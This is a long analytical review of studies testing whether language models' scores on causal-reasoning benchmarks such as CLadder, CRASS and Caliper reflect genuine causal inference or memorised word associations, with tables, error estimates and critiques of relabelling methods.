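Shrestha and colleagues tested newer models, most of which scored well above chance. They took 1,000 commonsense questions from CLadder and had GPT-4o write a fictive and a meaningless version of each, changing only the names, then checked the results by hand. In one question, the probability of high infant mortality is 54% for infants with nonsmoking mothers and 31% for those with smoking mothers. The fictive version gives the same percentages for high ice cream sales. They call this version "anti-commonsensical", but its causal links are invented and don't contradict common sense, so the accuracy of a model that relies on memory should fall towards 50%, not below it.

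The table lists the 13 models' scores on rung 3, ordered from weakest to strongest on commonsense content. The last two columns give the change from the commonsense score in percentage points.

| Model | Commonsense | Fictive | Meaningless | Change, fictive | Change, meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 50.3% | 43.2% | −4.0 | −11.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% | 53.3% | 58.8% | −1.7 | +3.8 |
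| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 50.8% | 47.7% | −5.7 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 64.3% | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.8% | 63.1% | 59.3% | −1.7 | −5.5 |
| WizardLM 2 8x22B | 68.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.1% | 68.8% | 68.3% | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 70.1% | 73.6% | 71.4% | +3.5 | +1.3 |
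| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.8% | 64.1% | −1.3 | −6.0 |
| o3-mini | 74.6% | 80.4% | 80.2% | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1% | 74.6% | 72.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.9% | 81.2% | 78.4% | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| Average | 66.8% | 66.3% | 64.1% | −0.5 | −2.7 |

To judge these changes, we need the number of rung 3 questions. The paper's appendix gives 197 for rung 3 and 398 for rung 2, but the two appear to be swapped. The four rung 3 query types add up to 397 questions, and the published averages can be reproduced only if rung 3 has 398. With 398 questions, the standard error is about 2.4 points for a score of 67% and about 3.3 points for the difference between two such scores. A change therefore needs to be roughly 6 to 7 points to pass the threshold of two standard errors.

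No model's change on fictive links is that large. The closest is o3-mini's, which is a rise in accuracy. Five of the 13 changes exceed one standard error, with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and WizardLM 2 doing worse and Nemotron and o3-mini doing better. Random error alone would produce about four changes of that size. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering.

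These standard errors are probably somewhat too large. The three versions of a question have the same structure and numbers, so a model will often get all three right or all three wrong. The difference between its scores therefore varies less than the formula implies.

However, the models' answers vary from one run to the next, because Shrestha and colleagues used a setting that makes them partly random. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the majority answer. On the fictive rung 3 questions, it scored 70.4% with three answers per question, 75.9% with five and 66.3% with ten. More answers should make the result steadier, yet these scores span almost 10 points, which is more than any fictive-link effect in the table.

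With meaningless names, the drops for Llama 3.1 8B (about three standard errors) and Mistral 7B (about two and a half) pass the threshold. Both models are small and were already close to 50% on commonsense content. Llama's 43.2% is also well below chance, which recall can't explain, because there is nothing to recall about random four-letter words. The model may have failed more often to give a clear yes or no, or defaulted to an answer that happened to be wrong more often.

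### A question about penguins

Wording can also lower a model's score on any kind of content. Shrestha and colleagues give a rung 3 question in which taking the stairs or the elevator affects the mood of penguins, and both the choice and the mood affect how many penguins die. The question is whether "my decision" harms penguin survival through penguin mood. This is a natural indirect effect, so the solver has to change the mood as the decision would, while holding the decision's direct effect fixed.

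The numbers are as follows:

| Choice | Share of penguins that are happy | Deaths among sad penguins | Deaths among happy penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 57% | 28% | 60% |
| Elevator | 22% | 35% | 74% |

If I take the stairs, about 46% of the penguins die (0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 28%). If the death rate for each mood stayed as it is with the stairs, but the penguins had the moods they would have had if I had taken the elevator, about 35% would die (0.22 × 60% + 0.78 × 28%). Choosing the elevator over the stairs therefore saves about 11% of the penguins through its effect on mood alone.

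The official answer is yes, the decision harms survival. That is correct only if "my decision" means taking the stairs rather than the elevator, and the wording allows either reading. A model could therefore do all the causal reasoning correctly and still be marked wrong. Ambiguities like this lower scores without producing a content effect, because they remain when the penguins are replaced with bakers or given a made-up name.

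### Why GPT-4o's scores differ so much

GPT-4o seems to reason about causes much better in one of these studies than in the other. Shrestha and colleagues report that it reached 60.5% with the method of Gendron and colleagues. In Shrestha and colleagues' own test, it scored 70.1% on commonsense questions from rung 3 and 84.3% on those from all three rungs.

Most of the difference between 60.5% and 84.3% comes from the types of question asked. Gendron and colleagues used only deterministic counterfactuals, while about 60% of the 1,000 commonsense questions were on rungs 1 and 2, where GPT-4o scored above 90%. Even on rung 3, fewer than a quarter of the commonsense questions were deterministic counterfactuals.

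Clarke and colleagues generated almost 10,000 new questions with CLadder's program and measured GPT-4o's accuracy on each query type. Weighting these accuracies by the number of questions of each type in the older sample gives GPT-4o's expected score on that sample. The last column gives the scores of a random forest that received no variable names.

| Query type on rung 3 | Questions in the sample of Shrestha and colleagues | GPT-4o, per Clarke and colleagues | Random forest without names |
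|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 137 | 71.1% | 99.0% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 95 | 61.7% | 48.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | 92 | 70.8% | 81.5% |
| Natural direct effect | 73 | 70.2% | 81.2% |
| Weighted average | 397 | 68.6% | 79.6% |

The weighted average of 68.6% is close to GPT-4o's actual score of 70.1%, and the model's 61.7% on deterministic counterfactuals is close to the 60.5% from the earlier method. So GPT-4o performed about equally well in both studies, and its overall score was higher in one because that test contained more of the questions it is good at.

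The prompt also matters. Gendron and colleagues had the model build a causal graph before answering, whereas the later test gave it only the question and an instruction to end with yes or no. More guidance doesn't always help, though, as a six-step causal prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on the commonsense rung 3 questions from 70.1% to 65.3%. That drop is only about one and a half standard errors.

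The prompt seems to make a much larger difference on rung 1. GPT-4o got 95.1% of the commonsense rung 1 questions right when the prompt asked for a yes or no only at the end, leaving room to calculate. Clarke and colleagues report 69.5% for marginal probabilities and 57.2% for correlations, the two main question types on that rung. Their prompt may have left no room to calculate, since they asked for one-word answers on another test in the same paper. On rung 3, GPT-4o's scores hardly differ between the two studies, perhaps because room to calculate doesn't help much if the model doesn't know what to calculate.

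The two studies also used different samples. The later study's 95 deterministic counterfactuals are too few to give a precise score, with a standard error of about 5 points.

### Mistakes that do not depend on the names

Shrestha and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 100 from GPT-4o mini and sorted them by their main fault. The sample covers all three rungs.

| Main fault | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
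|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the causal relationships in the question | 42 | 33 |
| Gives an intuitive answer without calculating | 23 | 40 |
| Takes the wrong probabilities from the text | 8 | 13 |
| Uses the wrong formula | 27 | 14 |

Recall could play a part in the intuitive answers, but a model can also answer intuitively from the numbers, for instance by comparing the two largest percentages and ignoring the rest. If the intuition came mainly from knowing the topic, GPT-4o mini should lose more accuracy than GPT-4o when the links are invented. Instead, it gained 2.2 points on rung 3, while GPT-4o lost 1.3, and both changes are within one standard error. Misunderstood relationships and wrong formulas make up 69 of GPT-4o's 100 errors, and a model can make these mistakes as easily on one topic as on another.

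A separate analysis of 50 errors GPT-4o made with the six-step causal prompt supports the finding that the causal graph is rarely the source of error. Only three occurred in the first step, extracting the graph. Eighteen occurred in the second, identifying the type of question, and the other 29 in the third and fourth.

### Letting a program do the calculation

If GPT-4o struggles to choose and apply a formula, it may do better when software takes over that work. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with a method they call causal program of thoughts:

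1. GPT-4o reads the question and writes a short program that uses DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference.
2. The program creates artificial data that match the probabilities in the question, and DoWhy estimates the causal effect from them.
3. GPT-4o receives the estimate along with the question and answers yes or no.

They also tried a "tree of thoughts" version of the six-step prompt, in which GPT-4o writes three candidates for each of the harder steps, gives each a score from 1 to 10 and continues with the best one. GPT-4o's rung 3 scores were:

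| Method | Commonsense | Fictive | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70.1% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Six-step causal prompt | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| Causal tree of thoughts | 76.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Causal program of thoughts | 92.5% | 90.2% | 87.4% |

Writing code raised all three scores by 21 to 23 points, about seven to eight standard errors. The software accounts for only part of that gain, because the code-writing prompt also included three worked examples, one from each rung, and a warning not to confuse the probability of X given Y with the probability of X and Y together. The plain prompt had neither. A fair test of the software would have given GPT-4o the same examples and warning but made it calculate without the software.

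The loss on meaningless names hardly changed, from 6.0 points without code to 5.1 with it. Scores are higher with code, so their standard errors are smaller, and 5.1 points is more than two standard errors. Python calculates the same way whatever the variables are called, so this loss must come from how GPT-4o reads the question, writes the program or interprets the result. For fictive links, the loss with code is 2.3 points, which is still compatible with no effect.

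GPT-4o's remaining mistakes also suggest that the difficulty lies in setting up the problem rather than in calculating the answer. In most of the failures that Shrestha and colleagues examined, GPT-4o had called the wrong DoWhy function, often because it had misidentified the question's rung on the causal ladder.

### Larger tests and newer models

Tests on many more questions allow finer comparisons, although they combine all three rungs. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) ran two open-weight reasoning models on more than 10,000 CLadder questions. They also reproduce GPT-4's original 2023 scores. CLadder's fictive questions replace one variable with something unrelated, so that ear shape might affect lung tar deposits. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on.

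| Model | Commonsense | Fictive | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 62.3% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023), six-step causal prompt | 69.3% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32 billion parameters | 77.6% | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.2–94.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 has two commonsense scores because it was tested on two sets of commonsense questions, with causal effects in opposite directions. Its average of about 94% is close to the 94.8% that three trained graduate students scored on 100 CLadder questions.

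None of the five rows has a fictive score more than two points below the commonsense one. GPT-5.5 answered over 10,000 questions in each set, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.3 points. Its fictive score is about a point higher than either commonsense score. This gap is probably real, but recall would make the fictive score lower. A slightly different mix of question types could explain the higher score.

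Vamosi and Forkert warned the two open-weight models in the prompt that answers might go against common sense. This warning may lead a model to set aside knowledge that would otherwise have influenced its answer, so these two rows show what the models can do when warned.

### Shortcuts that ignore the names

Scores of 94% are too high to come from guessing, but models might reach them by using a shortcut. Clarke and colleagues found that many of CLadder's questions follow patterns that reveal the answer. Questions about average treatment effects often state two probabilities first, one without the cause and one with it. A solver can answer these by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", while ignoring the rest, including the causal graph.

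Such patterns can predict most of the answers. A random forest trained on simple features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and the presence of phrases like "more likely", got 86.8% of all answers right. Its features did not include the variables' names, so replacing lung cancer with ice cream sales would barely change its score. It would therefore pass the test for content effects without doing any causal reasoning.

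On rung 3, the random forest would also have beaten most of the models that Shrestha and colleagues tested. Its average, weighted by their mix of question types, is 79.6%, and only DeepSeek R1 did better on the commonsense version. The models may not have used the same shortcuts, though, since the random forest learned them from thousands of CLadder questions with answers.

It is hard to establish whether the language models had seen such questions. Shrestha and colleagues asked their models to describe CLadder and complete three partial questions from it, and the models made things up or said they didn't recognise it. This is some evidence against word-for-word memorisation. But a model can learn a pattern from many questions without being able to recite any of them, and CLadder was already public when developers trained most of these models.

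When Clarke and colleagues also removed all the stated probabilities, which are needed to calculate the answers, the models they tested still scored at least 11 points above chance. The models must therefore have reached at least some correct answers without calculating them from the question, so equal scores on commonsense and fictive content are weaker evidence of reasoning than they first appear.

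Deterministic counterfactuals are the exception, because the random forest without names scored 48.6% on them, no better than guessing, so these simple shortcuts don't work there. GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning and 70.1% without it. With reasoning, the model may have used a subtler pattern that the random forest missed, but a score that high more likely came from following the stated rules.

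Clarke and colleagues do not split the 94.0% by kind of content, so accuracy on deterministic counterfactuals could fall when the links are fictive without the overall scores showing it. A large fall is unlikely, though. These questions make up about 14% of CLadder, so if their share is similar in the fictive set, a 10-point fall would lower the overall fictive score by 1.4 points. GPT-5.5's overall fictive score is a point higher than its commonsense score, so with such a fall, its accuracy on the other question types would have to be almost three points higher with fictive links than with commonsense ones.

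## What happens when meaningful names are replaced by labels?

In the last section, new names made little difference to most models. The effects were much larger in Caliper, a test from June 2026 that replaces the names in existing questions with labels such as X1 and X2. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on CLadder's intervention questions and by almost 30 points on CRASS. Yu and Zhou, who built Caliper, conclude that scores on causal tests reflect memorised word associations more than causal inference.

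Part of the fall has a simpler cause, which is that some questions no longer have an answer once the names are gone.

### How Caliper replaces the names

Each CLadder question comes with a list of its variable names. Caliper finds these names in the text and replaces each with a numbered label. It also replaces plurals such as "wives", and it starts with the longest names so that "tar deposit" becomes one label. The numbers and all other words stay the same.

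*Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up to Caliper, gives an example that can still be solved after labels replace the names. A husband sets the alarm with a probability of 77%. It rings with a probability of 76% if he has set it and 26% if he hasn't. The question is whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. In the relabeled version, an X2 sets an X3, but the calculation is the same: 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.65. Ringing is more likely, so the answer is no.

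The test rests on the principle, familiar from the first section, that a purely causal solver R must answer a question q and its relabelled version T(q) alike:

R(q) = R(T(q))

This holds only if both texts describe the same causal model. In the formal definition, CLadder's generator generates the question again with the new names. The published algorithm instead replaces words in the finished text, which may change its meaning.

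CRASS has no list of variables, and neither does e-CARE, a set of multiple-choice questions about likely causes and effects. In both, Caliper instead replaces every noun in the question and the options.

Yu and Zhou tested five small open-weight models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine larger ones, with 70 billion to about a trillion, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Max. On CLadder, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer, so the model could not write out a calculation before answering.

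| Test | Models | With names | With labels | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, rung 1 | 5 small | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| CLadder, rung 2 | 5 small | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| CLadder, rung 3 | 5 small | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| CLadder, rung 2 | 9 larger | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 4 small | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 larger | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 4 small | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 |
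| e-CARE | 9 larger | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 |

The CLadder scores for the larger models cover only interventions, so Caliper's evidence on CLadder's counterfactual questions comes from five small models, whose scores dropped by 1.0 to 5.8 points. With 500 questions per rung, the standard error of each drop is at most about 3 points, so no single drop is convincing on its own, although all five models scored lower. Accuracy on deterministic counterfactuals fell from 60.6% to 57.7%.

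Queries about average treatment effects, which belong to rung 2, had the largest drop of any query type, from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou see this as a sign of memorization, because sentences like "smoking causes cancer" are common in training text.

The averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, because it chose the same option every time. The scoring method probably caused this, since the same model got about 84% of the original CRASS items right in the follow-up, where Yu scored the options differently. Yu and Zhou instead call it an intrinsic limitation of some models of that size.

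### Questions that lost their meaning

Yu and Zhou give three intervention questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly when the variables had meaningful names but incorrectly when labels replaced them. In one, the alarm has a 42% chance of ringing for people who do not drink coffee and a 66% chance for people who do. The model had to say whether drinking coffee increases the chance that the alarm rings, and the correct answer is yes.

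CLadder's list for this question contains "drinking" but not "drink", so after the replacement the premise still describes people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". The text doesn't define X2. The answer is still "yes" if X2 means drinking, but "no" if it means avoiding. The model's probability for "yes" was close to 100% before the replacement. Afterwards it gave "no" a probability of 55%, which is reasonable for a question this unclear.

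Another example concerns a drug and freckles:

| | Takes the drug | Has freckles |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned the drug | 59% | 29% |
| Patients not assigned the drug | 18% | 30% |

Will taking the drug increase the chance of freckles? Assignment raises the share of people who take the drug by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by 1 point. If assignment affects freckles only through the drug, dividing the second change by the first gives the effect of taking it. The result is −1/41, or about −2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no.

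In the relabelled version, freckles are X3 in the data, but the question is about the chance of X2, which stood for "treatment" a few lines earlier. The text includes no probabilities for X2 as an outcome. Consistent replacement could not give "freckles" two labels, so this may be a slip in the printed example and not in the test itself.

In the third example, the replacement is clumsy: "having a sister" becomes "X3 a sister" everywhere. The same division still works. The assigned group is 40 points less likely to have a sister and 5 points more likely to have low cholesterol, so the effect is 5/(−40), or −12.5 points, and the correct answer is still no. The model switched to yes even though the replacement had left the problem solvable.

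These examples don't show how common the damage is, because Yu and Zhou picked the ones on which the model's confidence fell the most. They describe ungrammatical phrases as occasional but give no count. For a rough estimate of how much damage would explain the whole drop, suppose accuracy falls to 50% on damaged questions and stays the same on the rest. On interventions, the small models started at 61.8%, 11.8 points above guessing. If the damaged questions are a random sample, a drop of 7.6 points requires damage to 7.6/11.8, or 64%, of the questions. If the models originally answered all the damaged questions correctly, 7.6/50, or 15%, is enough.

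"Occasional" does not suggest 64%, but it could mean 15%. Someone could settle the matter by reading a few hundred of the relabelled questions.

Replacing names with labels causes similar problems outside causal reasoning. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" replaced by a location tag, nobody could know which countries to compare, and the model answered with a placeholder it had made up. In a medical question, the same procedure removed all but one of the answer options.

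### CRASS without its nouns

On CRASS the damage is much worse, because the items state no causal rules and a solver has to know what the things in them do. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* reproduces one about a woman who sees a fire. What if she had touched it? With its nouns replaced in Caliper's way, the item looks like this:

> An X1 sees an X2. What would have happened if the X1 had touched the X2?
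> (a) That is not possible.
> (b) She would have seen X2.
> (c) She would have been burned.
> (d) She would not have been burned.

The answer is (c) if X2 is a fire, (d) if it is a tree, and (a) if it is a rainbow. Nothing in the text identifies X2, so even a perfect reasoner cannot derive the answer. The equation R(q) = R(T(q)) fails here because the original question depends on the solver's knowledge of fire, which the solver cannot apply once the name is replaced.

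A shrewd test-taker would still choose (c), because people rarely write options about burns unless the question involves something hot. Hints like this in the remaining verbs may explain why the larger models still got 62% of the relabelled items right.

Interpreting the drop of almost 30 points requires knowing how people do on the relabelled items. People get about 98% of the original items right, but Yu and Zhou report no human scores for the relabelled ones. If people also fell to about 62%, the drop would not be specific to language models.

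Lost information would explain two further findings as well as lost memory cues would. Models changed from right to wrong more often on CRASS items with three or four replaced nouns (45%) than on items with at most two (30%). Scores also dropped in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test. If each combination were an independent coin flip, the probability of that would be about 4 in 100 billion. But all the models answered the same altered questions, so if the labels removed information needed to answer them, nearly every model should do worse.

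Yu's follow-up, however, offers some evidence that models can do more than guess on the relabelled items. Yu trained two Qwen models on CLadder questions in both their named and relabelled versions. On CRASS, the drop in accuracy from relabelling then shrank from 35.0 to 23.7 points for the smaller model and from 27.4 to 16.8 for the larger. When the training also included CRASS, the drop was only 5.5 points for each. But the models may have learned to exploit the remaining verbs, or they may have seen some of the test items, since CRASS has only 274 items and Yu's evaluation used 200. For the training that included CRASS, Yu also reports only the size of the drop, so it isn't clear whether accuracy with labels rose or accuracy with names fell.

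### No drop where there was nothing to lose

Yu and Zhou argue that damaged text cannot be the main cause, because labels that simply made questions harder to read should lower accuracy on every rung, and they did not lower it on rung 1. But rung 1 accuracy had almost no room to fall, since the small models averaged only 50.8% there with the original names. Only Qwen2.5-14B, at 55.0%, did noticeably better than chance.

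The same objection applies to their second check, which repeated the experiment on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. The drop on interventions vanished (−0.04 points on average), but the models were again close to chance before any replacement. Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every question, and Mistral 7B answered yes to 92% of them. Made-up words are also unlikely to appear in two grammatical forms, such as "drink" and "drinking", so the replacement probably did less damage to these sentences.

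The small models did no better than guessing on questions with made-up words, compared with 61.8% on familiar interventions. CLadder's generator wrote the made-up-word sentences whole, without search and replace. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that small models answering in one word depend on familiar names, regardless of the problems with the relabelled questions.

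It is less clear what the names contribute. If it is knowledge of the topic, the drop should be largest on topics where people already know the answer, and Yu and Zhou report that it is. These are average drops on interventions for the small models:

| Topic | Drop in points | Topic | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 21.3 | Tax | −1.7 |
| Candle | 18.5 | Simpson | −4.2 |
| Penguin | 18.5 | Orange | −4.4 |
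| Encouragement | 17.1 | Nature | −5.5 |
| Obesity | 16.7 | Water | −8.8 |

Smoking, with a drop of 12.1 points, also fits, but penguins do not. Yu and Zhou class penguins among the topics with strong prior knowledge, but nobody has prior knowledge of how stairs and elevators affect penguins' moods. They seem to have classified the topics by rank, calling the top five "high-prior" and the bottom five "neutral". The figures are also noisy, because 500 questions spread over many topics leave few for each. For penguins, the standard deviation across the five models is 20.4 points, more than the average drop.

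CLadder would allow a sharper test, because the numbers in some of its commonsense questions contradict common knowledge. If models answer from memory, replacing names with labels should lower accuracy where the numbers agree with common knowledge and raise it where they disagree. If the replacement only damages the text, accuracy should fall in both cases.

### A smaller effect in the follow-up

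Yu measured the drop in accuracy again on 1,000 commonsense questions from all three rungs. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters dropped by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Three of these models were also in the first test, where each dropped by about 4 points on average across the rungs. All four scored only 53% to 57% with meaningful names, so again their accuracy had little room to fall.

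The form of the label may also matter. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.0 point when the labels were "foo", "bar" and "baz", 3.5 points with X1 and X2, and 8.5 points with VAR_A and VAR_B. These labels are equally meaningless, so a loss of memory cues can't explain the differences. With so few questions, part of the difference is probably chance.

Training on both versions raised accuracy on labelled CLadder questions from about 54% to 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Most relabelled questions must therefore still contain enough information to predict the official answer, though not necessarily enough to work it out. In the coffee example, a model that compares 42% with 66% and detects the word "increase" will answer yes without knowing what X2 is. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on surface patterns of this kind reached 86.8%, about the same as the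 trained Qwen models.

Yu also asks whether labels remove information or whether the models misread information that is still there, and favours the second explanation. In one experiment, he copied Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the last word of a named question into its processing of the labelled version. The model then gave the same answer as for the named question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the state came from another question chosen at random. The copied state therefore largely determines the answer, but because it came from the version with names, the experiment doesn't show that the labelled text contained the missing information.

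### Room to calculate

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model that Yu and Zhou tested, dropped 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average drop for the nine larger models. Writing out its reasoning may have helped it calculate on CLadder and guess from the answer options what X2 stood for on CRASS. But about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

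Yu and Zhou also tried to improve the small models' accuracy with prompts. Five worked examples cut the average drop on interventions from about 7 points to 1.4, but mostly because several models got worse on the questions with names. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception. With examples, it answered 72.2% of the labelled questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the named questions without examples, so the labels did not prevent this model from answering well.

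With a four-step causal prompt, 48% of responses contained no yes or no. Many responses probably ended before reaching an answer, because Yu and Zhou stopped each one after 256 tokens (word pieces), which is fewer than 200 words of English. They infer instead that the prompt doesn't suit models of this size.

GPT-5.5, which could reason before answering, scored about the same on CLadder's made-up words as on its commonsense questions (see the last section). So Caliper's drops apply mainly to models that must answer without reasoning first.

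### Random strings in a human experiment

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, avoided most of the damage by writing whole prompts around meaningless names. They adapted a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, in which 48 students judged probabilities in short stories about society, the weather or the economy. The questions are about what is likely given what someone has observed, so they belong on rung 1 and are not counterfactual.

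Every story has two independent causes, C1 and C2, of one effect, E. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. In a typical question, the reader learns that mobility and urbanisation are both low, then rates how likely low interest in religion is, from 0 to 100. There are 11 such questions.

The researchers gave them to more than 20 language models in eight conditions, which combine three choices:

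- the original names, or random strings of ten characters such as "u8jzPde0Ig";
- the plain prompt, or one padded with irrelevant sentences;
- an immediate answer, or chain of thought first.

The stories leave out how common the causes are and how strongly they act, so no single answer is correct. Dettki and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the answers. One is explaining away, in which learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely if the effect is present. Another is independence, in which learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other if nothing is known about the effect.

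They also fitted a small causal model to each set of answers:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either. The average strength minus b measures how strictly someone sticks to the stated causes. A value of 1 means that each cause always produces the effect and that the effect never occurs without at least one of them.

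| Pattern | Students | Most language models |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away: how much likelier C1 is without C2 than with it, given the effect | About 0.1 | Well above 0.1 |
| Dependence: how much C2 changes the probability of C1, with the effect unknown | Clearly above 0 | About 0 |
| Strictness: average strength minus b | Lower | Higher, close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The students' weak explaining away is partly reasonable. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If the causes always work and nothing else produces the effect, explaining away should be 0.5: when the effect occurs without C2, C1 must be present, and when it occurs with C2, the probability of C1 stays at one half. If each cause has a strength of 0.8 and b is 0.2, the figure falls to about 0.27. Someone who allows for causes that the story leaves out should therefore explain away less, and the prompts don't specify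 whether to allow for them. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* may have kept their answers near the middle.

The effect of the random strings depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed nearly the same patterns in all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied a lot when it answered immediately but much less with chain of thought. Dettki and colleagues saw the same improvement in several other models. Irrelevant text made the answers fit the causal model less well, especially when combined with random strings, but chain of thought reversed much of this decline.

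The students saw only the original stories, so it is not known whether random strings would have confused them too. A string of ten random characters is hard to keep track of, so a model may make mistakes because it has trouble tracking the strings rather than because it can't use what it learned about economics.

The 2025 study, which gave the original stories to four older models, provides more direct evidence that knowledge of the topic can influence such judgements. In the fitted causal models, the strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 on average for each language model and by 0.12 for the students. Nothing in the stories made one cause stronger than the other, so the language models probably drew on what they knew about cities, religion and wealth. In the newer study, the overall spread of each model's answers did not differ significantly between the three subjects. That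 is a weaker check, because two stories can produce the same spread even if the answers to individual questions differ.

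## What happens when the premise contradicts what the model knows?

When a causal link contradicts common knowledge, a model's memory is misleading because it supplies a definite answer that is wrong under the premise. The model has little useful memory to draw on when the links are invented or the names are meaningless.

The algebra from the section on invented links shows how much harder this makes the test. There, c was the share of answers that a model computes, and m was the probability that its memory is right on commonsense questions. If the links run the other way, the same memory is right with probability 1 − m:

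Contradicted accuracy = c + (1 − c) × (1 − m)

The accuracy gap between commonsense and contradicted links is (1 − c) × (2m − 1), twice the gap between commonsense and fictive links. A model that computes 60% of its answers (c = 0.6) and remembers the rest perfectly (m = 1) would score 100% on commonsense links, 80% on fictive links and 60% on contradicted ones. So although researchers found small differences with fictive links, the differences with contradicted links could be larger.

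### Vegetarian cats

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) ran an early test of such conflicts in *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*. They adapted sentences from experiments on how people read and used them to test GPT-3 and four smaller models from 2018–2020. One item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them." The next sentence is about what families would feed their cats, and the researchers checked whether the model gave "cabbages" or "fish" the higher probability.

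A model might prefer "cabbages" because it has accepted the premise, or because the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" likelier in any nearby sentence. To distinguish these explanations, Li and her co-authors wrote a version whose second sentence begins "In reality". It still contains "vegetarians", but the right answer is now "fish". The table shows how often each model preferred the "cabbages" type of ending across more than 10,000 generated items.

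| Model | No context | After "If cats were vegetarians" (higher is better) | After "In reality" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 34.2% | 39.4% |

"In reality" hardly changed the smaller models' preferences, so they were mostly following the word cue. It did change GPT-3's, which suggests that GPT-3 could distinguish to some extent which world each sentence was about. But on a small set of items from the original experiments, "In reality" lowered GPT-3's preference only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

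A third experiment replaced the cats with "pets", whose diet isn't known in advance. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 73.8% of these items when it saw the last sentence alone, but mentioning vegetarians first lowered this to 47.6%.

Knowledge may also help a model follow a counterfactual premise. The more strongly a model preferred "fish" without context, the more strongly it tended to prefer "cabbages" after the counterfactual premise. Li and her co-authors suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about cats and fish may also have seen more hypothetical sentences about them. Choosing the right ending also requires knowledge of what vegetarians eat.

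### Stories with unlikely causes

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, used short stories that state every causal link. To create a conflict, they had a model list pairs in which the effect is the opposite of the normal one, such as a stressful job that makes someone happier or a lack of sleep that improves thinking. They then wove two or more of these pairs into one chain:

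stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved thinking

In the resulting story, a woman's demanding job keeps her from sleeping, the lack of sleep makes her euphoric, and her good mood sharpens her mind. In this story the job does lead to her happiness, through the lost sleep, but a model that answers from memory will say it does not.

GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge. It did poorly on stories that contradicted it, and its accuracy on these tended to fall as the chains grew from 4 events towards 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same trouble. Both did far worse than two smaller Llama models. The researchers suggest this may be because the larger models had more training data and therefore stronger priors.

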